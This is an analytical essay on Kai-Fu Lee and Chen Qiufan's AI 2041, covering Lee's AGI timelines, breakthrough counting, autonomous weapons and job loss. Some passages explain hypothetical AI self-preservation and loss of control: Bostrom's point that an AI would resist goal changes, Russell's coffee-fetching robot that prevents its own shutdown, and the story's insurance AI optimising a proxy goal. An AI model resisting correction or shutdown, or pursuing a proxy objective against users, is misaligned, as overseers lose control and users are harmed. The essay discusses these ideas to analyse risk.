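# Chen Qiufan and Kai-Fu Lee on superintelligence and existential risk in AI 2041

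## The book, its authors and Lee's views before it

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a book about artificial intelligence by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, and Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction novelist also known as Stanley Chan. Currency, an imprint of Random House, published it in the United States in September 2021. Each of its ten chapters pairs a short story by Chen, set about twenty years ahead, with an essay by Lee on the technology in the story. Most of the book is about fairly near-term concerns, such as deepfakes (convincing faked video), driverless cars, job losses and weapons that pick their own targets. Lee thought machines far more intelligent than people were unlikely to exist by 2041, and the book covers them only briefly.

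Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, held senior posts at Apple, SGI and Microsoft, and ran Google's Chinese business from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm in Beijing. According to Liu's (2021) WIRED profile, *Sci-Fi Writer or Prophet?*, Chen studied literature and film at Peking University and wrote fiction on the side while working in marketing at Baidu, Google and a virtual-reality start-up. He left to write full-time in 2017. His earlier fiction made him an unlikely co-author for an optimistic book about AI. His best-known novel, *Waste Tide*, follows a workers' uprising in a dump for electronic waste, and in his first published story aliens give humanity a marvellous technology and then enslave people with it.

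The idea was Lee's. He wanted stories that would teach readers how AI works, and he told Liu that he needed a partner who understood the technology and could also tell a good story. Chen was a former Google colleague, and the two had another connection: an institute at Lee's firm had built a program that writes fiction in Chen's style. (A story containing some of its passages won first prize in a Shanghai competition with an AI judge.)

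Lee and Chen describe their method in separate introductions to *AI 2041*. Lee began with what he called a technology map, which estimated when each technology would mature, how long developers would need to gather data and refine the AI, and how easily companies could turn it into products. He added likely regulations and other obstacles, along with dilemmas that might make good plots. Chen then invented the characters, settings and storylines, and Lee alone wrote the analytical essay that follows each story. Lee therefore contributed much to the stories' premises, but a character's opinion is not evidence of what either man believes.

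| Story by Chen | Main subjects of Lee's essay |
|---|---|
| 1. The Golden Elephant | Deep learning, big data, internet and finance applications |
| 2. Gods Behind the Masks | Computer vision, deepfakes, biometrics, AI security |
| 3. Twin Sparrows | Language processing, the language model GPT-3, AGI and consciousness, education |
| 4. Contactless Love | Healthcare, robotics, automation during the Covid pandemic |
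| 5. My Haunting Idol | Virtual and augmented reality, brain-computer interfaces |
| 6. The Holy Driver | Autonomous vehicles, smart cities |
| 7. Quantum Genocide | Quantum computers, bitcoin security, autonomous weapons and existential threat |
| 8. The Job Savior | Job displacement, universal basic income |
| 9. Isle of Happiness | Happiness, personal data, privacy |
| 10. Dreaming of Plenitude | Post-scarcity economics, the future of money, the singularity |

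### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve AI sets off rapid, self-reinforcing gains. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) reports that many experts expect machines to begin such cycles of improvement once they reach AGI, and he treats superintelligence as the natural end of the process. The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and nobody can foresee the changes that follow.

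An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. If alignment fails, the result could be loss of control, in which a system causes harm by pursuing aims that people did not intend and cannot correct. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which is possible even with a perfectly obedient system.

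None of these definitions mentions consciousness or feeling. Lee's often did, which makes some of his statements harder to compare with other writers'.

### The 80 percent rule

Lee called the stories "scientific fiction" and, in his introduction to the book, limited them to technologies that already existed or could reasonably be expected to mature within twenty years. He put the likelihood of each arriving by 2041 at more than 80 percent, though he granted that he might have overestimated some and underestimated others. He avoided predicting fundamental breakthroughs and mostly extended existing technologies into industries that had barely begun to use them.

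In the introduction, Lee bases the 80 percent figure on his work advising governments and on forty years in AI research, product development and investment, which taught him how long a technology takes to get from an academic paper to a widely used product. He gives no calculation for the figure. His experience is good for judging how fast known methods will spread, but less helpful for judging when researchers will find new ones.

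The rule excluded some machines from the stories before any argument about them began. In his summary of *AI 2041* for the Next Big Idea Club, a subscription service for non-fiction readers, Lee complained that science fiction too often relies on impossible technologies, and his two examples were time travel and "self-conscious robots". The rule also barred breakthroughs, and Lee already believed that AGI would need several, so the stories could not include it. Barring conscious robots would not by itself have excluded superintelligence, since a machine might outthink everyone and feel nothing.

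This test seems a reasonable way to choose settings for stories meant to teach, but it is a poor way to sort dangers. A technology with a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2041 fails it, as does one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the fiction gives readers no way to tell which is which. Extinction is worth worrying about at odds far below 80 percent because the loss would be so large. Readers have to turn to Lee's essays and interviews to learn what he thought of the odds.

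### Why the book is hopeful

Chen left out the killer machines for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Around the time of publication he told Spry, in *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*, that he had seen enough dystopian futures in science fiction. He and Lee felt some urgency about offering a more optimistic and plausible picture, because people must be able to imagine a future before they can create it. He hoped readers would come to see AI as a helper "rather than terminator".

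Chen was a little more pointed a few months later in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling*, an interview by Haime (2022). He said that films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had given the mass audience a "false narrative" about AI. He wanted a more realistic attitude, partly so that young people would go into the research. He and Lee had decided on a positive book when they first planned it. They chose the optimism before the stories existed, so it should not count as a conclusion they reached by working through the scenarios.

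Chen and Lee also had to negotiate how to tell the stories. Chen told Liu that he leaned towards darker endings and Lee towards positive ones. He said Lee thought of a narrative as a sequence of steps, rather like a manual, while he himself preferred to keep a story ambiguous. Some of that ambiguity survived, and Chen told Haime that some readers found the book bright while others called it the darkest thing they had ever read.

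Chen did not claim that AGI was impossible. He told Spry that teaching AI to learn from small amounts of data, as the brain does, might lead to it, and he named this among the prospects that excited him. He thought people feared AI partly because they projected hostility onto the unknown, as he believed they had in the Crusades and the Cold War. He also attributed the fear to misuse, biased data and systems that nobody can explain.

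Lee also wanted a hopeful book, and his case for hope was closely tied to his view that the fears were mistaken. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, a TIME article adapted from the book, Lee (2021) described talk of an AI-driven apocalypse as usually "speculative or exaggerated". In the book's introduction he blames the public's gloom on science fiction, news coverage that favours bad outliers, and famous people whose expertise lies in business, physics or politics. He may well be right about where the fear came from, but it could still be justified. At a Computer History Museum event in October 2021, he also worried that too much negativity could become self-fulfilling.

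### What Lee had said about AGI before

By 2021 Lee had been making this case for at least four years. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 opinion piece for The New York Times, he wrote that the singularity and machine control of humans were interesting questions but "not pressing", because they concerned situations that might not arise for hundreds of years, if ever. He knew of no path from the best existing tools to general AI. He saw the urgent problems as mass unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor, within and between countries.

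Lee was blunter in an undated essay on his firm's website, apparently from about the same time. He wrote that predictions of superintelligence had no engineering basis, and that existing systems each master a single domain and stay strictly under human control. He argued that people who forecast a singularity were assuming a recent boom would keep compounding. Continued exponential growth would need scientific breakthroughs that he thought unlikely for a hundred years, though he conceded that he could not absolutely guarantee that scientists would never make them.

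In both pieces Lee defined "general AI" very strictly. The Times article required self-awareness and the ability to feel emotions, and the essay required desires too. A program that could do every office job and all of science but had no inner life would not have qualified. So when Lee wrote in 2017 that there was no known route to general AI, he was partly making a claim about machine consciousness, which is much easier to be sceptical about. The worry about loss of control, however, is mostly about what a system can do.

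At an October 2018 event covered in Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, Lee said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was AI's only breakthrough in about seventy years. He considered the famous results in Go and cancer diagnosis applications of deep learning, and he told the audience not to expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries". If big ideas come that rarely and AGI needs several more, AGI is a long way off.

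The one breakthrough Lee counted is the weak point in his argument. Quartz dates it to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two doctoral students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on the enormous collection of labelled images that Fei-Fei Li had assembled, and became the first team to pass 75 percent accuracy in the ImageNet recognition contest. Lee writes in the introduction to *AI 2041* that deep learning had been around for many years, but that only recently had there been enough computing power and data to show what it could do. By that account, the breakthrough came largely from scale. Counting new ideas would then be an unreliable way to predict the date of the next breakthrough, which might depend more on bigger machines than on another researcher like Hinton.

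Lee drew a different lesson, that industry had barely begun to use the existing idea. In 2018 he was promoting his book *AI Superpowers*, about the rivalry between the United States and China. On the podcast Voices in AI's *Episode 74*, he called AGI "still a long way out" and said he did not put high odds on its invention. He agreed with his host that if all AI research stopped that day, industry might need another ten or fifteen years just to apply the known methods. He also guessed that AI could displace 20 to 45 percent of jobs within fifteen years. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Google China Head Foresees AI Crisis* noted that *AI Superpowers* identified this destruction of whole job sectors as the "real AI crisis". Lee saw it up close because his firm was investing in companies whose products replaced loan officers, cashiers and dishwashers.

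*AI Superpowers*, as quoted by the interfaith group AI and Faith, said there were no known algorithms for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. It put AGI many decades away, "if not centuries", and said humanity might never reach it.

Two years later Lee repeated part of this almost word for word. In an interview published in 2020 as Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he said again that there was no known algorithm for AGI and no clear engineering route, and he called the subject overhyped and a source of unnecessary fear. He was more specific about what was missing. AGI would take a string of advances, each at least as large as deep learning, and together they would have to give machines

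- learning across many domains, and learning that does not depend on the domain;
- an understanding of natural language;
- commonsense reasoning and planning;
- the ability to learn from a small number of examples.

This definition is more useful than the ones from 2017 because researchers can test for most of its criteria. Self-awareness, humour and love now came later, as things that "emotionally intelligent robots" might need once AGI existed. Lee again declined to rule out the breakthroughs.

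His time estimates had also shortened, from possibly hundreds of years in 2017, to many decades and perhaps centuries in 2018, to "many decades" in 2020. These were loose phrases, some from interviews, and the change may mean nothing. None of them committed him to a date, but in the book, whose premise fixed the year, Lee wrote that he did not expect the singularity by 2041.

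## Why Lee thought superintelligence would not arrive by 2041

In his summary of Lee and Chen's book for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee predicted that AI would grow more capable but "will not become super-intelligent in 20 years". He argues this at greater length in the book's essay after "Twin Sparrows", a story about two orphaned boys with AI companions. There he says he does not believe deep learning will become AGI by 2041, this time defining AGI as "matching human intelligence in every way". He refers readers to the last chapter for the singularity.

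### The argument in the book

Lee thought that people who expected superintelligence relied too much on faster computers. In the summary, he describes their theory as the belief that exponentially faster computers will produce exponentially smarter AI. He agreed that faster machines, more data and better algorithms would keep adding to the tasks at which AI beats people, but he did not think they would give AI creativity, common sense or love. He argued that nobody knows how to teach a machine these things because nobody knows how the human brain learns them. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, a 2021 interview with Gardels for the magazine Noema, he similarly said that researchers might never reach true AGI unless they could make AI smarter "without just throwing more data and computing power at it".

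In the essay, Lee names six things that researchers had made little progress on or did not even understand: creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking (working out what would have happened if something had been different), emotions and consciousness. Readers have copied out the passage in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, and the review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes the same list. Lee thought solving these problems would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning". AI had produced only one great breakthrough in over sixty years, so he considered a dozen in twenty years unlikely.

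The step about the brain is the weakest. Lee insists in the same essay that an AI's mind is different from a human one. If so, engineers may not need to understand the brain at all. One of his own examples suggests that an AI can gain an ability its developers didn't know how to teach. In 2021 he said on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that GPT-3 could write a limerick about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss, although nobody had programmed it with the idea of a limerick. Five years earlier, he had not expected the method to work so well.

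### A dozen breakthroughs in twenty years

Lee published no calculation, but a simple one illustrates how much his conclusion depends on his numbers. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every 65 years. The expected number in 20 years would then be 20/65, or about 0.31. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−20/65), or about 26 percent, and the chance of twelve or more would be about one in a quadrillion.

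The table gives the chance of getting enough breakthroughs within twenty years at this rate and at some faster ones.

| Average rate | At least one | At least three | At least twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 65 years | 26% | 0.4% | practically nil |
| One every 10 years | 86% | 32% | 0.0001% |
| One every 5 years | 98% | 76% | 0.09% |
| One every 2 years | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 30% |

A single breakthrough is thin evidence for a rate. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of one goes up to about 5.6, but even 5.6 breakthroughs in 65 years would mean fewer than two in twenty years. If superintelligence required twelve breakthroughs, and if the pace of the past sixty years continued, Lee was right to be confident that it would not arrive by 2041.

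Lee did not explain how he arrived at a dozen breakthroughs, and that number matters more to his conclusion than the rate. At one breakthrough every five years, twelve by 2041 would still be very unlikely, while three would be likely. He seems to have assumed that the six obstacles were mostly separate problems, each needing a discovery or two. But deep learning had brought large advances in image recognition, speech recognition, Go and protein folding with the same basic method.

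Lee was also inconsistent about what counted as a breakthrough. When Harbinger asked whether AI was moving faster than he had predicted, Lee replied that nobody can predict new technologies. He said he had not known about large pre-trained language models four years earlier, and he expected more "breakthroughs like that". He was sure the book had missed "a couple of big ones". In the foreword to the paperback, written in mid-2023, he calls the transformer, the network design behind these models, a "breakthrough". A Google team had published it in 2017, four years before Lee counted only one breakthrough. He may have used the word loosely in the conversation and the foreword, but by that looser count there were two breakthroughs from 2012 to 2017.

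### AI that improves AI

Some believers in the singularity did rely on speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, gave a version of the argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He reasoned that if computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them then take over the research, the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, after which speed is infinite unless physical limits prevent it.

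The best-known version of this argument is older and does not depend on faster chips. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The need for breakthroughs is no objection to this argument, because the machines would make them.

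The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in a rough formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the system does most of the research on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom thought extra hardware could also speed up a takeoff, but the explosion comes from the feedback between the system's intelligence and its ability to improve itself.

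Lee could give a decent answer to I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines. If AI lacks creativity and reasoning, it cannot do original research, so this cycle of improvement cannot start until people have made the missing discoveries at their own pace. Good's forecasting record also helps Lee's case, since Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was.

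But AI could speed up research before it matches people in every way. It might write the code, run the experiments and search for better algorithms while people choose the problems. The rate of breakthroughs would then rise well before AGI arrived, and sixty years of research by people would be a poor guide to the next twenty. In his TIME article, Lee predicted something somewhat similar in manufacturing, where service robots would replicate, repair and even partly design themselves within twenty years, but he did not extend the idea to AI research.

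### Goals without feelings

Two of Lee's six obstacles, emotions and consciousness, are not needed for the usual argument about loss of control. Bostrom argued that a system of almost any level of intelligence could pursue almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, the system would usually be more likely to achieve it by staying in operation, gathering resources and stopping anyone from changing the goal. A system that plans well could therefore resist people without feeling anything.

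In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks readers to imagine that they have analyzed a program's code and predicted that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious should not change their prediction, because they based it on what the code does. In his other well-known example, a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

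In 2020 Lee told Project Syndicate that self-driving cars would not suddenly start "waking up" and band together into a superintelligent network. He was surely right, but he was arguing against a scenario that neither Bostrom nor Russell expected.

Lee was much closer to Russell on badly chosen goals than his remarks about the singularity suggest. A passage from the book on Goodreads describes "the danger from single-mindedly optimizing a single objective function", meaning the quantity that engineers tell an AI to maximise. Lee's example is social media. He told Bremmer in a 2021 podcast interview, *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, that the algorithms maximise the minutes people spend watching. This is not the same as giving people what they want, so the algorithms can gradually turn viewers into people they would rather not be. Lee called this a "misalignment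 of interest". Russell also uses social media as an example, and treats it as an early and fairly mild case of the general problem that machines pursue the objective people gave them rather than the one they meant.

Lee and Russell disagreed about what would happen as the optimiser grew stronger. Lee saw a conflict between companies and their users, in which the company can adjust the optimiser. Russell feared a machine capable enough to stop people from adjusting it. Such a machine would need to be good at planning and persuasion, but it would not need an inner life.

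### A different kind of mind

Lee's best reply is that his opponents are measuring AI on the wrong scale. He told Gardels that people ask whether a machine can play chess, then Go, and then whether it will become self-aware, as if each success were a step towards being human. He thought it natural but "somewhat narcissistic" to compare everything with ourselves, and said that advances in AI were not necessarily creating "a superset of human qualities". So in the book he suggests dropping AGI as the ultimate test. He expected AI to beat people at more and more tasks by 2041, while people remained much better at many others and perhaps found some new ones.

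This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence is a single scale, with people at one level and superintelligence at the next. It also fits how AI had developed, with superhuman results in some tasks and silly mistakes in others. If progress stays that uneven, a machine that outdoes people in nearly every field might not arrive for a long time, though AI could still transform the economy.

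Lee's argument is less convincing as reassurance. A machine that was hopeless at comforting a child could still be dangerous if it had the abilities that matter in a conflict, such as planning, programming and persuasion. Bostrom agreed with Lee that an AI's mind might be nothing like ours, and that worried him. He wrote that an AI could have motives far less human than those of a green, scaly alien. People can often guess what others will do because they have so much in common, and they would lose that advantage with a truly different mind.

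### Whether there was time to wait

Lee's timeline was not far from those of the alignment writers. Bostrom reported surveys of AI experts whose combined median estimate was a 50 percent chance that, by 2040, machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. That is a lower bar than Lee's, so the two views overlap more than the dates suggest. Russell was more cautious than the experts and guessed that superintelligent AI might take about eighty years. Like Lee, he thought several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, including a real grasp of language and common sense.

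Russell accepted much of Lee's forecast and still thought the problem urgent. He compared it to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to begin work, because nobody can be sure how long a defence would take to build. The urgency depends on both the time left and the time needed, and Lee estimated only the time left.

Russell also doubted that experts can see breakthroughs coming. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky (2017) collected similar cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent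 sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that no event would give everyone a clear and respectable signal to start worrying about AGI, so people who waited for one would start work too late.

These inventions arrived earlier than expected, but others, including Good's machine, have taken longer than predicted, so the stories do not show that AGI is near. They are better evidence that even an expert's sense that a technology is far off is a poor guide to when it will arrive. Lee said much the same when he told Harbinger that new technologies cannot be predicted. If so, his forecast of "unlikely by 2041" should have left a sizeable chance that he was wrong, and Russell's point about preparation applies to that chance.

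### The six obstacles since 2021

Reasoning is the one of Lee's six obstacles that AI has most clearly overcome. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both models kept to the contestants' time limits, wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and scored at the gold-medal level.

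AI has also shown creativity, at least in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 had needed 49. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less on its own, apparently with a new proof. AI has solved much harder problems since then. Mathematics is an easier case because a computer or an expert can check the answer. Whether AI is equally creative in fiction, where there is no such check, is a matter of opinion.

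Software tasks give some evidence about how well AI can plan. The research group METR measures how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI has a 50% success rate. In March 2025, that length was about an hour for the best model. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was around fourteen hours, with a wide margin of error. Tasks that long require some planning. They also require counterfactual thinking, since finding a bug means working out what the program would have done with a different line. Strategy over years, in business or politics, is harder to test, and people still dispute how good AI is at it.

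Those advances took far fewer than a dozen breakthroughs. The systems behind them are still deep neural networks. The main additions were the transformer, much more data and computing power, and training that rewards models for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning. Whether these count as one breakthrough or three, the same few methods helped with four of Lee's six obstacles. His doubts about data and computing power also look too strong, although better training methods mattered too.

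The assumption of a constant rate of breakthroughs has also become harder to defend. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The reduction is very small, but it is a real case of AI improving AI, and the historical average of one breakthrough in sixty years doesn't reflect anything like it.

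Emotions are a mixed case because Lee wrote of "how to model" them, which could mean recognising feelings or having them. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models standard tests of how well people understand and manage emotions. The models averaged 81 percent, against 56 percent for people, but a high score is no evidence that a model feels anything.

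Consciousness is still as disputed as it was in 2021. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Better performance does not settle whether a system is conscious. Lee seems to have counted consciousness as part of AGI, as he did in 2017, so his forecast could still prove correct in 2041 even if machines by then did every kind of intellectual work better than people.

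## The dangers the book put first

In 2021 Lee saw an existential threat to humanity in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, rather than in superintelligence. He describes this threat in the essay that follows "Quantum Genocide", the seventh story in *AI 2041*. Penguin, the book's British publisher, warns in its blurb of AI's "existential perils for life as we know it" and lists autonomous weapons and technology that inherits human bias as the new risks.

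### Autonomous weapons

In Chen's "Quantum Genocide", a terrorist uses AI to hunt down and kill business leaders and other prominent people. The danger is therefore misuse of AI rather than loss of control over it. In a review for 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, the computer scientist V. Jagannathan describes a mad scientist, drones and a Kazakh hacker who saves the world from genocide. Lee (2021), in *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, calls the plot "Unabomber-like", after the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs.

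Lee adapted that article from the book, and The Atlantic published it on 11 September 2021. Low cost is central to his argument. He writes that an experienced hobbyist could build a drone for less than $1,000 that finds a particular person and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Someone who sends a drone also risks much less than a suicide bomber, who has to die. The drone could recognise a face or a way of walking, or follow a phone signal, so a killer could target one politician or a whole group of people.

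Lee's evidence that such drones already existed is mixed. He says one nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018, but by most accounts people flew the drones in that attack by remote control. The attack shows that explosive drones were cheap, not that they could find targets on their own. His other example, the Israeli Harpy, does search an area for targets and destroy them, though its makers designed it to attack radar stations.

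Lee thought fear of retaliation had kept nuclear weapons in check, since a government that launches missiles can expect missiles in return. That fear might not restrain someone who sends a swarm of drones, because the victims may never learn who sent it, or the sender may be a terrorist group with no territory to hit back at. Governments would build these weapons because they expected their rivals to, and small countries could afford them too. Lee also feared that fighting would escalate too quickly for people to stop it, perhaps as far as nuclear war, since a weapon without common sense cannot understand the consequences of an attack. He treats AI's lack of common sense as a danger here, though elsewhere he gives it as a reason not to expect superintelligence by 2041.

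Most of this supports a fear of mass killing rather than extinction. Lee writes that a swarm of 10,000 drones could wipe out half a city for as little as $10 million. But if each drone carries enough explosive for one person, 10,000 drones can kill at most 10,000 people, or half a city of 20,000. At Lee's price, one drone for every person alive would cost more than $8 trillion, roughly three times the world's annual military spending, even if none missed. Anonymity makes a small attack tempting, but so many drones would be very hard to build in secret, and anyone preparing to attack everybody would not stay anonymous for long.

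The route through nuclear war is more plausible. It requires a government to blame the wrong country, or to retaliate before it knows whom to blame, and frightened governments could do either. But nuclear weapons would then cause most of the deaths, and many researchers doubt that even a full nuclear war would kill everyone.

Lee might have had a better case with tyranny. It can be an existential risk without killing everyone, because humanity would lose much of its future if nobody could ever overthrow the regime. In *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese, Robbins (2021) complained that the book ignores what "corrupt and self-serving tyrants" could do with AI. He was thinking mainly of total surveillance, which could keep the worst rulers in power. Autonomous weapons would also help such rulers by replacing soldiers, who sometimes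 refuse to fire on a crowd.

Lee quotes Stuart Russell in support. Russell expected range, speed and payload to limit these weapons more than any flaw in their AI, and he expected armies to deploy them "in the millions". The quotation suits Lee because it describes a catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence. Russell also feared machines that people could not correct, but Lee's article omits that fear. The two fears are compatible, and an AI that escaped human control would be more dangerous in a world already full of armed drones.

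### From the essay to Geneva

Lee was not very hopeful about any of the remedies. Requiring a person to approve every killing would give up the speed that makes the weapons useful, so a country trying to win an arms race might refuse, or cheat. Bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons had worked reasonably well, but the United States, Britain and Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Regulators would need to define an autonomous weapon and find a way to catch violators. Lee also raised the idea of countries agreeing to fight all future wars with robots, or only in software, but admitted that this was hard to picture.

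A month later he was gloomier. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), which covers his talk at the Computer History Museum, reports the view that it was probably too late for a complete ban or for a rule that only people may pull the trigger. Lee proposed legislation, along with hardware that would detect harmful use. He hoped the book would get experts talking about global standards, but feared it might take a catastrophe to make governments act.

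Five years later, on 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to start drafting an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years. The chair said that all 128 participating states had accepted it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

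The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the weapons, complained that governments had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year.

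Lee judged the politics well, since two of the three governments he named in 2021 were still resisting in 2026. His warning about speed looks less certain. Activists at the talks said that drones that choose their own targets had been used in a few conflicts, but that armies had not yet adopted them widely.

### Jobs, fakes and privacy

Lee treated the other harms as serious but survivable, the largest being unemployment. In "The Job Savior", set in San Francisco, a basic-income scheme has failed and a company tries to find work for people AI has displaced. In *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Lee said that AI would replace 30 to 40 percent of jobs within twenty years. He also expected inequality between countries to grow.

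Lee expected a slow recovery. At the museum event he predicted that displacement would peak within five to fifteen years, that unemployment would take 20 to 25 years to level off, and that many more interesting jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear. Someone who lost a job at thirty could be close to retirement by then. Workers might also retrain for less routine jobs only to see AI take those too. Mal Warwick on Books quotes Lee's warning in *AI 2041* that unchecked AI might create "a new caste system", with an AI elite at the top and the "powerless struggling masses" at the bottom.

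"Gods Behind the Masks" is about deepfakes in Lagos that manipulate public opinion. Lee told ITU that human eyes could already barely spot a fake, and that detection would become an arms race in computing power. He wanted websites to scan for deepfakes the way computers scan for viruses, and accepted that some would get through. Cameras could instead certify a picture when it was taken, but he thought replacing every camera would take twenty years.

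"Isle of Happiness" is about privacy. An AI on an artificial island collects everything it can about its rich guests to make them happy. In his TIME article, Lee proposed protecting privacy with a group of techniques he called privacy computing. One of them, federated learning, trains an AI across many separate devices or servers, so the AI's owner never sees the data they hold. Another trains the AI on data that the owner cannot decrypt. Lee conceded that this did not yet work for deep learning, but he expected significant progress over twenty years.

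### The insurance company that disliked a boyfriend

The first story, *The Golden Elephant* (Chen, 2021), comes closest to the alignment problem. A family in Mumbai has an insurer that uses AI to adjust their premium according to how they behave. The family shares its data, and a set of apps begins to give advice, much of it good. The father gives up smoking and drives more carefully, the grandparents remember their medicine, and the eight-year-old son eats fewer sweets.

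But the teenage daughter, Nayana, already likes a classmate called Sahej, and the apps work to keep the two apart by interrupting her whenever she looks at his page and raising the premium when she phones him. Sahej, who comes from a Dalit family, at the bottom of India's old caste system, works out why. The AI's only goal is to make the premium as low as possible, and although nobody taught it about caste, it learned from users' histories that reflect past discrimination. Sahej calls this "objective function maximization".

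This is misalignment on a small scale. Nayana's parents want her to live a long and happy life, but the AI optimizes for cheap insurance. The two goals lead to the same advice about cigarettes but different advice about Sahej, and where they differ, the AI gives the advice that lowers the premium. Deleting caste from the records would not solve the problem, because the AI never needed that label.

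The apps also behave a little like the systems that worried Bostrom, who expected an AI with almost any goal to gather resources. Personal data is a resource here, since more of it improves the recommendations and lowers the premium. When Nayana asks for more time to consider sharing her data, the apps send her more discounts.

But the AI has no way to stop her. At the end she walks with Sahej towards his neighbourhood, once a vast slum, while her phone buzzes with warnings. She can ignore the phone, the company can change the AI's target, and a government can force the company to change it. Lee could reasonably treat the problem as a fixable design fault because people keep those powers.

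The fix may still be harder than Lee suggested. The insurer in the story already promises federated learning, and Nayana compares the promise to a farmer reassuring a turkey a week before Thanksgiving. Even if the company kept its word, the technique would only protect her data from other people, and the harm to her comes from the AI's goal. In the TIME article, Lee proposed aligning companies' interests with users' long-term wealth, knowledge or happiness instead of their clicks and spending. That is a better target, but somebody has to measure it, and Wolfe (2022), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, took "Isle of Happiness" to be a demonstration of how hard happiness is to quantify.

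### Circuit breakers and second attempts

Lee's general remedy was technology plus regulation. He wrote in TIME that technical solutions are often the best answer to problems that technology causes, citing anti-virus software and the circuit breaker, which protects people from electrocution. He thought regulation was necessary, but that companies also needed incentives to behave well. Watchdogs could put pressure on them by publishing figures on complaints, fake news and bias. He was confident that with these measures people would deal with AI's risks as they had dealt with those of every earlier wave of technology.

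Both of his examples depend on learning from accidents, since engineers worked out how to prevent electric shocks and computer viruses after people had experienced them. Anti-virus software is the better comparison for a capable AI, because virus writers study the defences and look for ways round them, while electrical safety involves no such opponent. It is also less comforting, since some viruses still get through after decades of work.

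Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn this way with superintelligence. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, which cannot kill everyone, but their methods must also work on the first system that can, under conditions they have never been able to test. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

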